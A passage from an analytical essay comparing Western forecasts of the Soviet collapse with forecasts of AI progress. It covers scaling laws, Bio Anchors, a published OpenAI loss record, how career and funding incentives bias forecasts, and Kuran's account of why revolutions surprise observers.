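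Émigré economists offered another source of evidence. Igor Birman, the best known of them, thought that Soviet living standards were much lower than Western calculations implied. Specialists largely dismissed him and other émigrés. They had some reason for caution, because people who have left a country may exaggerate its faults, and memories of empty shops cannot measure a national economy. Birman was also wrong about when Western discussion of Soviet economic problems began. But émigrés had seen how officials compiled the figures, something Western economists could not observe.

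Murray Feshbach used Soviet sources to discover that infant mortality was rising and to document the extent of alcoholism, which shows that data from the Soviet state did not have to mislead. The government controlled those figures just as it controlled the figures for steel, but Feshbach chose to look them up. An economist who wanted to know how much the country produced had no particular reason to open the tables on infant deaths. Specialists' own questions, as well as Soviet secrecy, therefore narrowed the evidence they saw.

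### What a scaling law holds fixed

AI forecasters also share a model, an equation that predicts a network's loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the network the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability was 50%, 2.3 if it was 10%, and zero if it was 100%. The network's overall loss, also called its log-perplexity, is the average over every token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text.

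In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss.
- *N* is the number of parameters, which are mostly the network's weights, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because text is never completely predictable. The fitted value was 1.69.
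- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having a network of limited size. *A* was 406.4 and α was 0.34.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from having limited data. *B* was 410.7 and β was 0.28.

Doubling *N* multiplies the size term by 2^−0.34, or about 0.79, a 21% reduction. The table starts from the 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens of Chinchilla, the model DeepMind trained to test its conclusions.

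| Parameters | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 140 billion | 0.066 | 0.163 | 1.919 |
| 280 billion | 0.052 | 0.163 | 1.905 |

The first doubling roughly doubles the computation needed for training and lowers the loss by less than 1%. The second roughly doubles the computation again and lowers the loss by even less. A forecaster who expects computation to keep growing at a steady percentage rate should therefore expect loss to fall more and more slowly as it approaches *E*.

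That conclusion holds only while the method stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained the five constants from networks of similar design, trained in a similar way on similar text. If engineers change the design or clean the data better, any of the constants may change. The formula has no term for such a change, so a forecaster can try every possible value of *N* and *D* without considering a new method.

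The constants are uncertain even when the method is unchanged. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to check DeepMind's fit and had to recover the data from a published chart. They got noticeably different values, including 0.37 for β.

Methods have changed a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public bodies of text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data cut the computation needed for a given score on a set of benchmarks by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7.

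Small experiments may miss some of the most important changes. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a design saves 10% of the computation at a small scale but makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. Few people outside the biggest companies can afford to test a design at the larger scale.

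### Bio Anchors and one misjudged rate

The best-known forecast built on this kind of reasoning is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020 and usually called Bio Anchors. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain and biological evolution as guides to how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She then estimated when someone could afford that much. The date depended on how quickly chips became cheaper, budgets grew, and better algorithms reduced the computation required. Her median estimate was about 2050.

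Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, but in 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If the gains from data and models multiply, the smaller experiments by Patel and Han imply a halving about every thirteen months.

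| Time to halve the requirement | Reduction over ten years |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 16 times |
| 13 months | About 550 times |
| 8 months | About 33,000 times |

A simplified calculation shows how much the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can change a forecast date. Suppose the required computation costs a million times more than anyone will pay, budgets stay fixed, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. If better algorithms also halve the amount of computation required every two and a half years, the gap closes in about 25 years. If they halve it every eight months, the gap closes in about ten and a half. A forecast that assumes the slower rate when the faster one is correct will be about 14 years too late, even if everything else in it is right.

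In 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. Bio Anchors gave a number for each assumption, which most forecasts about the Soviet Union did not. Other researchers could therefore measure algorithmic progress, compare it with her figure and see which part of the forecast was wrong, something they could not have done with Hough's "highly likely".

### The fall in OpenAI's loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders a rare chance to compare the trend they had assumed with a company's internal record. It published the loss of 13 base models (models that have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning) on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. In the accompanying essay, Pachocki argued that AI companies should adopt this measure as a shared basis for safety standards.

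overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4, from 2023, about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 was the one that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance that the model gave to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

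Two days later METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its analysis. Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the points, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it. At the earlier rate, loss would have taken almost seven years to fall from GPT-4's level to 0.76.

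The multiple depends on how METR fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times. The multiple also depends on how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. So between 2022 and 2025, perplexity seems to have dropped once, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and then levelled off, rather than declining gradually. The steep fall began with GPT-5.3.

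When Anthropic published its own curve in December, METR found a less obvious acceleration. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, though the two companies used different test data and their figures are not directly comparable.

Some of the pattern may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to guess, so an uncorrected figure would make the later models look worse and could hide some progress during the plateau. The token change would then account for some of the contrast between the two periods, but not for the rapid fall in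 loss in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokens again.

Techkoll reports that two measures of what the models could do, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks) and METR's own index, also show no break at the time of the acceleration. As a possible explanation, three METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer chains of reasoning, and that OpenAI relied more on this at some times than at others.

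There is good evidence that models with similar loss can differ in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) studies reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. With loss held constant, their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed much of the progress between 2023 and 2025, and one who tracked only benchmarks could have missed the change in pretraining in 2026.

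### What outsiders could have known

None of the obvious ways to forecast OpenAI's loss would have predicted how fast it fell in 2026. With steady growth in computation, the scaling law implies a curve that gradually flattens. Extending the straight line from 2022 to 2025 would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02 between February and November 2026, but the fitted line fell by almost 0.12.

Better access to data might have made some forecasts worse. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay written before OpenAI released its record, reports that in early 2024 people were saying pretraining had hit a wall. If those people had seen OpenAI's loss at the end of 2025, they would have found almost three years of evidence in their favour and might have become confident just before the plateau ended. To avoid that mistake, they would have needed to know why loss had stopped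 falling, because a fundamental limit and a fixable engineering problem could produce the same flat line.

Some clues to the cause were public. Many observers knew about the pretraining trouble in gw's explanation, and around March 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a forthcoming model, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. An attentive outsider could have raised their estimate of the odds of a jump at that point. But gw assembled these clues after seeing the chart, when it was easy to tell which ones mattered. In March, most forecasters would sensibly have discounted Brockman's description because he was praising his own company's next product.

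Outsiders also knew which test OpenAI used. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them saying that the company's internal codebase was still its best held-out test. But outsiders did not know how successive models had scored, and they could not run the test themselves. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* explains that the base models behind GPT, Claude and Gemini are not openly available. Magic, an AI company, could compare its work only with models whose developers had released the weights.

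Without such measurements, outsiders had to rely on indirect signs. The essay on a possible acceleration examined benchmarks, company revenue and the price of renting computation. It concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. That was a reasonable reading of the public evidence. The loss record does not refute it, because loss could have fallen faster for other reasons.

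Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against the computation used for training, which would be the most helpful figure but is still unpublished. If OpenAI used far more computation, the old scaling law may still hold and the company has moved further along the same curve. If it used a similar amount, its method has improved and the old constants no longer apply. The two cases call for different forecasts. Davidson thinks companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and he has asked them to publish the results.

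AI forecasters therefore depend on their subject for data, much as Sovietologists did. A company decides what to measure, when to publish and how much to leave out. OpenAI released its record while its loss was falling steeply, not during the long plateau. This does not prove that it was waiting for good news, and Pachocki says that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood. Kaplan says that laboratories rarely share such data. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative in assessing how far AI had sped up the company's research.

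The comparison has limits. OpenAI's competitors can respond with their own figures, as Anthropic did within two weeks, and anyone can test a released AI model directly. Western economists had no such access to a Soviet steelworks. Outsiders can learn a good deal about what AI systems do, but they are much closer to the Sovietologists' position when they want to know how training is going.

### The case for following the trend

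Forecasters still have good reason to extrapolate, because the usual alternative is expert judgment, which often does worse. In his long study of political forecasts, published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that even his best experts struggled to beat simple rules such as assuming that the recent rate of change would continue.

Bio Anchors, for example, assumed slower algorithmic progress than OpenAI researchers had already measured in image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose the slower rate deliberately, partly because researchers had been working directly towards success on that image test and could not do the same for transformative AI. The adjustment was thoughtful, but it made the forecast worse, because the measured trend was closer to the later estimates.

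The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one of the best examples of successful extrapolation. OpenAI's researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own codebase by fitting a scaling law to much smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The law's constants still applied to GPT-4 because the researchers had trained the small models with the same methodology. An outsider forecasting the models of 2026 could not be sure that the constants would still apply.

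Forecasters can also test a trend before relying on it. Epoch AI tried several kinds of curve and checked how well each one predicted results it had held back, then settled on separate trend lines for ordinary models and reasoning models. This is a fairer test than choosing the curve that looks best on a chart, but nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before the first ones arrived.

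Extrapolation can also predict too much. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared two kinds of estimates of the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the work would take a person. One kind was extrapolated from benchmarks, and the other came from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A benchmark trend can continue as expected and still be a poor guide to messier work. The data on real work also came from the companies, which collected it and decided to release it.

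## How careers, money and professional identity bear on forecasts

A field can miss a sudden change because its members share a model and rely on the same data, even if none of them gains from the mistake. The claim that careers, money and professional identity affect forecasts adds a motive to this explanation. Such a motive can affect forecasts through selection into the field, publication and promotion, funding, and attachment to past statements. Each of these would leave different evidence.

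Selection can bias a field's forecasts before its members have careers to protect. People who think an approach is hopeless rarely spend years on a doctorate in it, and those who lose faith in it tend to leave. If selection produces the bias, beginners should already agree with their seniors, and specialists should keep their views after they retire, when their forecasts no longer affect their income.

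The need to publish and win promotion affects the forecasts of people already in the field. A young researcher who expects referees to reject an unusual forecast may leave it out of the article. When this kind of pressure leads people to publicly state views they don't hold, it is called preference falsification. If such pressure affects what specialists publish, their forecasts would be bolder in private than in print, and bolder in print once they had a permanent post.

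Funders influence which questions researchers study, and researchers may also slant their answers to please them. If so, forecasts should differ between groups with different funders, and should shift when funding does.

Forecasters can be attached to their past statements even when they have no money at stake. Someone who has told students for twenty years that a system is stable can't say otherwise without admitting an error. If this affects forecasts, we should expect specialists with a public record to change their minds more slowly than newcomers who see the same evidence.

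In real cases the channels are hard to separate. After the 1905 Russian revolution, Leon Trotsky correctly predicted that if the Bolsheviks seized power, they would create a one-party state under a dictator. Lipset and Bence note that he gave up this analysis when he joined the Bolsheviks in 1917. His new position may have changed his forecast, or he may have joined because he had already changed his mind.

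### Careers in Soviet studies

Kennedy-Pipe summarises Michael Cox's three reasons why academics failed to expect the Soviet collapse: universities train academics to work on small, specialised topics, academics dislike prediction, and most social scientists are better at analysing stable structures than radical change.

None of Cox's reasons is specific to Soviet studies. A specialist in French politics has much the same training, so the same reasons imply that academics will miss upheavals everywhere. The dislike of prediction comes closest to a career incentive, because a scholar may gain little from a correct forecast and lose standing over a wrong one. But that would explain why scholars made no forecast, not why many Sovietologists said that the system would last.

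Peter Rutland blamed doctoral training, and in Cox's collection he called much of the research it produced "nonsense on stilts". The training had made students narrow without giving them deep knowledge of the Soviet Union. Rutland (1990), in *Sovietology*, reviewed 87 dissertations on Soviet domestic politics that students in the United States and Canada completed between 1976 and 1987. Only 17 of the students had done any research in the Soviet Union, 18 had apparently used no Russian-language sources, and only ten made systematic comparisons with other countries.

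Some Sovietologists had put great effort into weak data. One student counted the political items in the contents pages of 162 Soviet journals to see whether the totalitarian model or a rival that emphasised interest groups fitted better. Another coded 500 speeches and articles by members of the Politburo, the party's top committee. In the results, the keenest advocates of reform were two leaders with a reputation as strong conservatives.

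Rutland also accused the field of groupthink, which normally means that members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. His own figures cast some doubt on that diagnosis. Thirty-eight universities awarded the dissertations in Soviet domestic politics, each averaging about one every four years, so most students had no one nearby working on the same subject. If they thought alike, they probably picked it up from their reading. Jerry Hough, who expected the Soviet framework to last, was among the authors they cited most. Rutland did not read dissertations on other countries, so his survey cannot establish that Soviet studies trained people worse than the study of other countries did.

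Randall Collins's experience is the most direct evidence that academic publishing filtered forecasts. Lipset and Bence say that he had difficulty publishing his 1980 forecast of Soviet decline in academic journals because it contradicted accepted scholarly wisdom. It appeared in 1986, in a book of his own essays. Still, a referee could have honestly doubted an argument that inferred one country's fate from the general behaviour of empires. Other scholars also got such views into print. Brzezinski's 1969 collection included essays by Brzezinski himself and by Merle Fainsod, one of the most respected people in the field.

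That collection also contains a small hint that an academic career made a difference. Two of the six contributors who took collapse seriously were academics, compared with six of the eight who did not. But with only fourteen people, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in six.

### Money and politics in Soviet studies

The American government was involved in Sovietology from the start. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, the historian David Engerman described a network of "scholars, spies, and soldiers" who built the field from scratch after the Second World War. A Joint Committee for Slavic Studies planned the work centrally. This shows that the government had influence, but not that it wanted to hear that the Soviet Union was stable.

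Richard Pipes made the harshest accusation in *Where Sovietologists Went Wrong*, an extract from his memoirs. He says that the government and private foundations funded the field lavishly, and that its members shut out scholars with significantly different views. By his account, scholars could disagree about how stable the regime was, but they could not call it unstable. He thought nothing could change the specialists' minds, because "here science coincided with self-interest."

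Pipes taught at Harvard and knew these people, so his testimony deserves some weight. But he names no excluded scholar or refused grant, and he had a stake in the dispute, having spent much of his career disagreeing with them. Dissent also did not always end a career. Pipes kept his chair, and Kennedy-Pipe mentions that another contributor to Cox's collection, Terry McNeill, had made his name as a conservative analyst of the Soviet Union.

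His description of the field as "lavishly funded" may also fit the years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, but it fits poorly with the later years, when specialists most needed to notice the Soviet Union's decline. Rutland counted an average of only eight dissertations a year on Soviet domestic politics, with three in 1980 and three in 1982. He cites a 1988 review by Dorothy Atkinson, which found that Soviet and East European studies struggled in the late 1970s and began to recover in 1983.

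Critics have also blamed the same funding for opposite errors. Pipes thinks Sovietology's Cold War origins made it conciliatory toward the Soviet Union, because scholars who feared nuclear war wanted to bring the two sides together. He says people commonly believe those origins made it hostile. The funders also didn't reliably get the research they wanted. The economist Vladimir Kontorovich argues in *Reluctant Cold Warriors* (2019) that academic economists largely neglected the Soviet military sector, although concern about Soviet military power was the main reason for funding their work.

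The specialists' shared interest in the Soviet Union's survival was limited too. Cox wrote that the collapse buried the discipline, but Ronald Hill argued in the same collection that people trained in the old Sovietology were still essential for understanding Russia. A specialist could also gain from predicting the collapse. Collins and Todd are better known today than most of the cautious scholars who disagreed with them.

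The political explanations have a similar problem, because a political climate can encourage false alarms as easily as false confidence. Vladimir Shlapentokh argued that American Sovietologists' views reflected the political climate in the United States more than Soviet realities. *Bias and Blunders in American Studies on the USSR* makes much the same complaint about a different mistake. Well-informed journalists and officials had repeatedly predicted that the Soviet regime was about to collapse, turn capitalist or attack the West. In 1956 one public figure said Soviet communism had twenty years left.

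Lipset and Bence think political sympathy partly explains Sovietologists' failure to foresee the Soviet collapse. They describe most Sovietologists as left-liberals, who found it hard to accept that state planning would not work. Bernard Levin and President Ronald Reagan, from the right, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, from the anti-Stalinist left, were all inclined to believe the worst of the Soviet system. In 1983 Reagan said, against the advice of the CIA and the Defense and State Departments, that the last pages of communism's history were "even now" being written.

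Someone inclined to believe the worst of a regime will tend to predict its fall whether or not it is about to fall, so one correct prediction does not show better judgment. Left-liberal sympathy also cannot explain why the older scholars, many of them refugees from communism or Nazism, mostly expected the Soviet state to survive.

Cox later put more weight on ideas than on academic life in explaining the failure. His *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?* traces it to specialists' theories of how the Soviet system worked, and concludes that few analysts could have predicted the events of 1989 to 1991.

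### How scientists respond to new ideas

Most of the evidence on Sovietologists' motives comes from recollections. Researchers have tested more carefully whether such motives shape the views of natural scientists. They usually start from a remark by the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, rather than because it convinces those opponents.

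In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues checked this against British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The few who still rejected the theory after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. But the great majority of the scientists who accepted it had done so by 1869, and among them the older scientists accepted it as quickly as the younger ones.

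Geologists' acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of moving plates, contradicts Planck more directly. Peter Messeri traced the publications of 96 North American earth scientists during the 1960s and early 1970s. Those who adopted the idea by 1963, when most colleagues still thought it absurd, had been working on average 19 years longer than those who had not. Younger scientists adopted it faster only after strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, suggest that the older scientists had more secure jobs and so could risk holding an unorthodox view.

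Seniority is a poor measure of how much a forecaster has at stake. A professor may have thirty years of work to defend, but a researcher without a permanent job has more to lose by backing a theory that hiring committees consider foolish.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is the best test of whether eminent scientists hold their fields back. It covers 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, an algorithm found the other papers on the same narrow topic. The algorithm matched papers by their subject words, without using citations or collaborations, and produced 3,076 small subfields.

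The researchers matched these with 31,142 subfields in which comparable stars were still alive. The matched stars were of similar age and had published similarly cited papers in the same journals and years. The researchers measured the effect of a death as the change in output in the subfield that lost its star, minus the change over the same period in the matched subfields. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths.

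| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the 1% most cited in science | +38% |
| By all authors | +5.2% |

The total number of papers rose even though the output of the star's co-authors fell steeply, because they had written only about 11% of the papers. The overall rise is small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the increase among scientists who had never worked with the star, and that increase was still growing five years after the star's death.

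Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had previously worked in other fields, not from the star's direct competitors. These papers addressed the subfield's central questions, but they cited newer research and mostly did not build on the star's work. They also did not overturn what the field already believed.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The stars had not kept them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 sat on federal grant review panels in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals. After a star's death, outsiders' output rose by about 13% where the star had been cited more than the median, and by about 4% elsewhere. The stars' allies may have done more than the stars to keep outsiders out, since outsiders' output showed no clear rise where unusually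 many of a star's co-authors had sat on grant panels. Both comparisons are correlations, because the subfields may have differed in other ways.

The results suggest that a field can neglect an approach without anyone suppressing it. A forecaster who looks for rivals to the dominant method will then find few, and may conclude that no good ones exist. But the study measured what scientists published, and those scientists may still have judged the future of their fields well. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the findings to fields where research needs so much capital that a few large teams do most of it, which fairly describes research on the most advanced AI.

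Journals may be a weaker filter than Collins's experience suggests. *Is novel research worth doing?* examined peer review at 49 journals. If reviewers were protecting their own ideas, they should have marked down unusual papers more than editors did. Editors did like novelty more than reviewers did, especially at the biology journal *Cell*, but reviewers did not substantially penalise it. Competitions for research funding, however, do tend to select against novel proposals. If Soviet studies worked in the same way, an unusual forecast was more likely to hurt a scholar's grant application than a journal submission.

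Sobchuk and Beheim call the evidence for Planck's remark mixed, partly because some studies look at departures from a field and others at arrivals. They measured the two separately in 23,162 works of fiction that 6,177 authors published between 1850 and 1940. Topics changed more because authors came and went than because individual authors switched subjects, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures. Novelists do not need laboratories or grants, so the ratio may not apply to science. Still, the topics that newcomers choose may give forecasters an earlier sign of change in a field than the retirement of its leaders.

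### The stakes in current AI

Sovietologists worked mainly for universities and governments, whereas much of the research on large AI models takes place inside companies whose value depends on the results. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Over roughly the same period, companies went from building about a tenth of the largest AI models to building nearly all of them.

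These companies have made very large bets on the current approach. In November 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over the following eight years. He expected it to end 2025 with revenue running at just over $20 billion a year. Those commitments make sense only if AI keeps improving and customers pay much more for it, so a long stall would be a disaster for OpenAI and the firms that build its data centres.

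Staff have a personal stake as well, because AI companies pay many of them partly in shares. In October 2025, according to Reuters, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A researcher with $2 million in shares would lose $1 million if a stall in AI progress halved the company's value.

That loss does not necessarily bias what the researcher believes. An employee who privately expects a stall, and is allowed to sell, does best by selling before anyone else expects one. Owning shares gives staff a clear reason to sound confident in public, but it also rewards them for forecasting accurately in private. Outsiders can't reliably infer those private forecasts from share sales, because people also sell to buy a house or spread their risk.

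Company money also affects what researchers study. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed the topics of AI preprints in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) and found that their range had recently stopped widening, even as the field grew. Research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computation.

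Hardware reinforces the concentration. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better. Today's AI chips are very fast at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. A method that needs a different kind of calculation runs slowly on them, so its early results look poor and few people work on it. Chipmakers then have little reason to design chips for it.

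Neither finding proves that AI researchers are biased. When a method works much better than its rivals, it makes sense for researchers to put most of their effort into it. But this concentration leaves less evidence about the alternatives. No other method comes close to today's models, but nobody has spent comparable sums on developing one.

### The direction of each bias

University researchers may have the opposite interest to company staff. In *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated*, a 2023 guest post on the writer Alexey Guzey's website, Hoskins argues that academics put human-level AI decades away because admitting it might be close would make them irrelevant. Universities reward novelty, but the best AI systems at the time still used the transformer, a network design from 2017, and had improved mainly through more computation, more data and careful engineering.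 If that were enough to reach human-level AI, the methods on which most academics had built their careers would be worth little. Hoskins thinks this helps explain why so many of them insist that AI needs new scientific ideas.

Hoskins also offers two possible reasons, other than self-protection, why academics' forecasts of AI progress were too slow. Most academics could not use the strongest models before their release, and they had formed their expectations when neural networks barely worked. Hoskins does not compare academics who had more to lose with those who had less, and so does not show that self-protection affected their forecasts.

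One of his predictions, that most experts would not change their timelines because of progress from scaling, was wrong. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, from companies as well as universities, and asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier. If the researchers were protecting their self-image, that did not stop them from bringing their forecast forward by 13 years soon after ChatGPT appeared.

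Some of the disagreement between companies and universities could come from who chooses to work at each. Hoskins describes people who stay in universities because they want independence and big theories, and who would dislike maintaining a system that dozens of strangers had built. People who already believed in scale had more reason to join a company. The two groups would then disagree even if no one's pay or reputation depended on the answer.

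The table shows the direction in which each group's interests should bias its forecasts. These are inferences from what each group stands to gain or lose, not measurements.

| Group | Chance of a stall | Chance of replacement | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders raising money | Too low | Depends on who would own the new method | Too high |
| Researchers skilled in today's methods | Too low | Too low | Unclear |
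| Academics who work on other methods | Too high | Too high | Too low |
| Founders of companies with a rival method | Too high for today's approach | Too high | Too low, except from their own method |
| Groups that raise money to prevent AI disasters | Too low | Unclear | Too high |

How a new method would affect company leaders depends largely on whether it would run on the chips they have already bought. If it would, replacing the current method might cost them little, and a laboratory that discovered the new one first would gain. If it needed entirely different hardware, their expensive data centers would be full of unsuitable machines.

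Researchers skilled in today's methods have mixed interests in AI progress accelerating. It would raise the value of their shares, but AI that did AI research might take over their jobs. A researcher with many shares and little attachment to the work would want acceleration, while one with few shares who loves the work might not want to believe it will happen.

Critics can have as much money at stake as the people they criticise. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that is developing an alternative to language models. His technical case may be right, but he now gains if investors accept it.

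The claim about stakes applies only to people who depend on the current approach. The academics Hoskins criticises may underrate acceleration because their careers do not depend on it.

### Why a motive does not refute a forecast

Sovietologists who had a stake in the Soviet Union's survival could still be right to predict it, and for decades they were. A forecaster's stake should affect how much weight listeners give the forecast, but it does not make the opposite forecast more likely to be true.

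An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a listener thinks AI progress is equally likely to continue or stall. A forecaster with no stake predicts continued progress 80% of the time when progress will continue and 30% of the time when it will stall. For a company scientist, the figures are 95% and 80%. Bayes' rule gives the probability the listener should assign to continued progress after hearing each forecast.

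| Forecaster | After a forecast of continued progress | After a forecast of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | 73% chance that it continues | 78% chance of a stall |
| Company scientist | 54% chance that it continues | 80% chance of a stall |

The company scientist's optimism is very weak evidence that progress will continue, because the listener would probably have heard it even if a stall were coming. It should still raise the listener's estimate slightly, so treating it as a sign of trouble would be a mistake. If the same scientist forecasts a stall, the listener should take that forecast at least as seriously as a warning from someone with no stake.

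It can be hard to tell whether a forecast really goes against the forecaster's interests. A laboratory that expects to invent the next approach to AI loses little when its researchers doubt the current one, and may even attract researchers who want to work on the next. When Google DeepMind researchers report such doubts, they may therefore be acting against their employer's interests less than they seem to be.

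Motives are also too easy to find. If an academic says that human-level AI is far away, a critic can attribute the forecast to fear of becoming irrelevant, or, if the same academic says it is near, to the grants that exciting forecasts attract. Since a critic can find a motive for either forecast, finding one gives no reason to doubt that forecast more than the other.

When a forecaster publishes their reasoning, readers can check it without knowing the forecaster's motives. Researchers found the weak assumption in Bio Anchors without needing to know what Cotra stood to gain. Motive matters more when a company scientist says that unpublished results look promising, because outsiders can judge the claim by little except the scientist's record and interests.

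## Why some sudden changes may be impossible to date in advance

A forecaster with good data and no stake in the outcome can still miss a sudden change if its timing depends on something nobody can observe. The economist Timur Kuran thinks this is true of revolutions. If he is right, career and funding pressures may have had little to do with specialists' failure to foresee the revolutions of 1989.

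His explanation is preference falsification. People who dislike their government keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, because protesting alone is dangerous. Each person's silence makes the opposition look weaker to everyone else. A government can therefore seem secure until a small event brings a few people into the streets. Others then see they are not alone, and the government's apparent support can vanish within weeks.

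In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) gathered evidence that three earlier revolutions surprised almost everyone involved. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure, and the Soviet Union supported him until his last few weeks in power. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, publicly insisted that the monarchy was about to fall. But in spring 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive, and in December Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa expired the next April. Early in 1917, weeks before revolution began in Russia, Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see it.

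Bias cannot easily explain these cases, because the Shah and Khomeini had opposite interests and both had strong reasons to judge correctly. The cases are not a fair sample of revolutions, though, since Kuran chose them because they had been surprises.

The East German revolution surprised most East Germans. Four months later, the Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation, asked them whether they had expected it a year earlier. According to the New York Review of Books, 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it was a total surprise. Given hindsight bias, even fewer had probably expected it at the time.

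Kuran also looked for people who had predicted the collapse of communism and, according to the same article, found only Amalrik. He seems to have overlooked Collins, Todd and several others, so the surprise was less complete than he thought. But most of them identified weaknesses in the Soviet system without accurately dating its end, which is what we would expect from his theory.

### Ten people and one changed mind

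In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing two things. One is how others will treat them, which depends on how many people are on each side. The other is the discomfort of pretending. They ignore their own effect on the outcome, because one person among millions hardly changes it. Someone joins the opposition when

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

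- *S* is the share of people they expect to support the opposition publicly.
- *x* is their private view, from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's).
- *F* and *f* are the social rewards of siding with the opposition and with the government. Each grows with that side's share of support.
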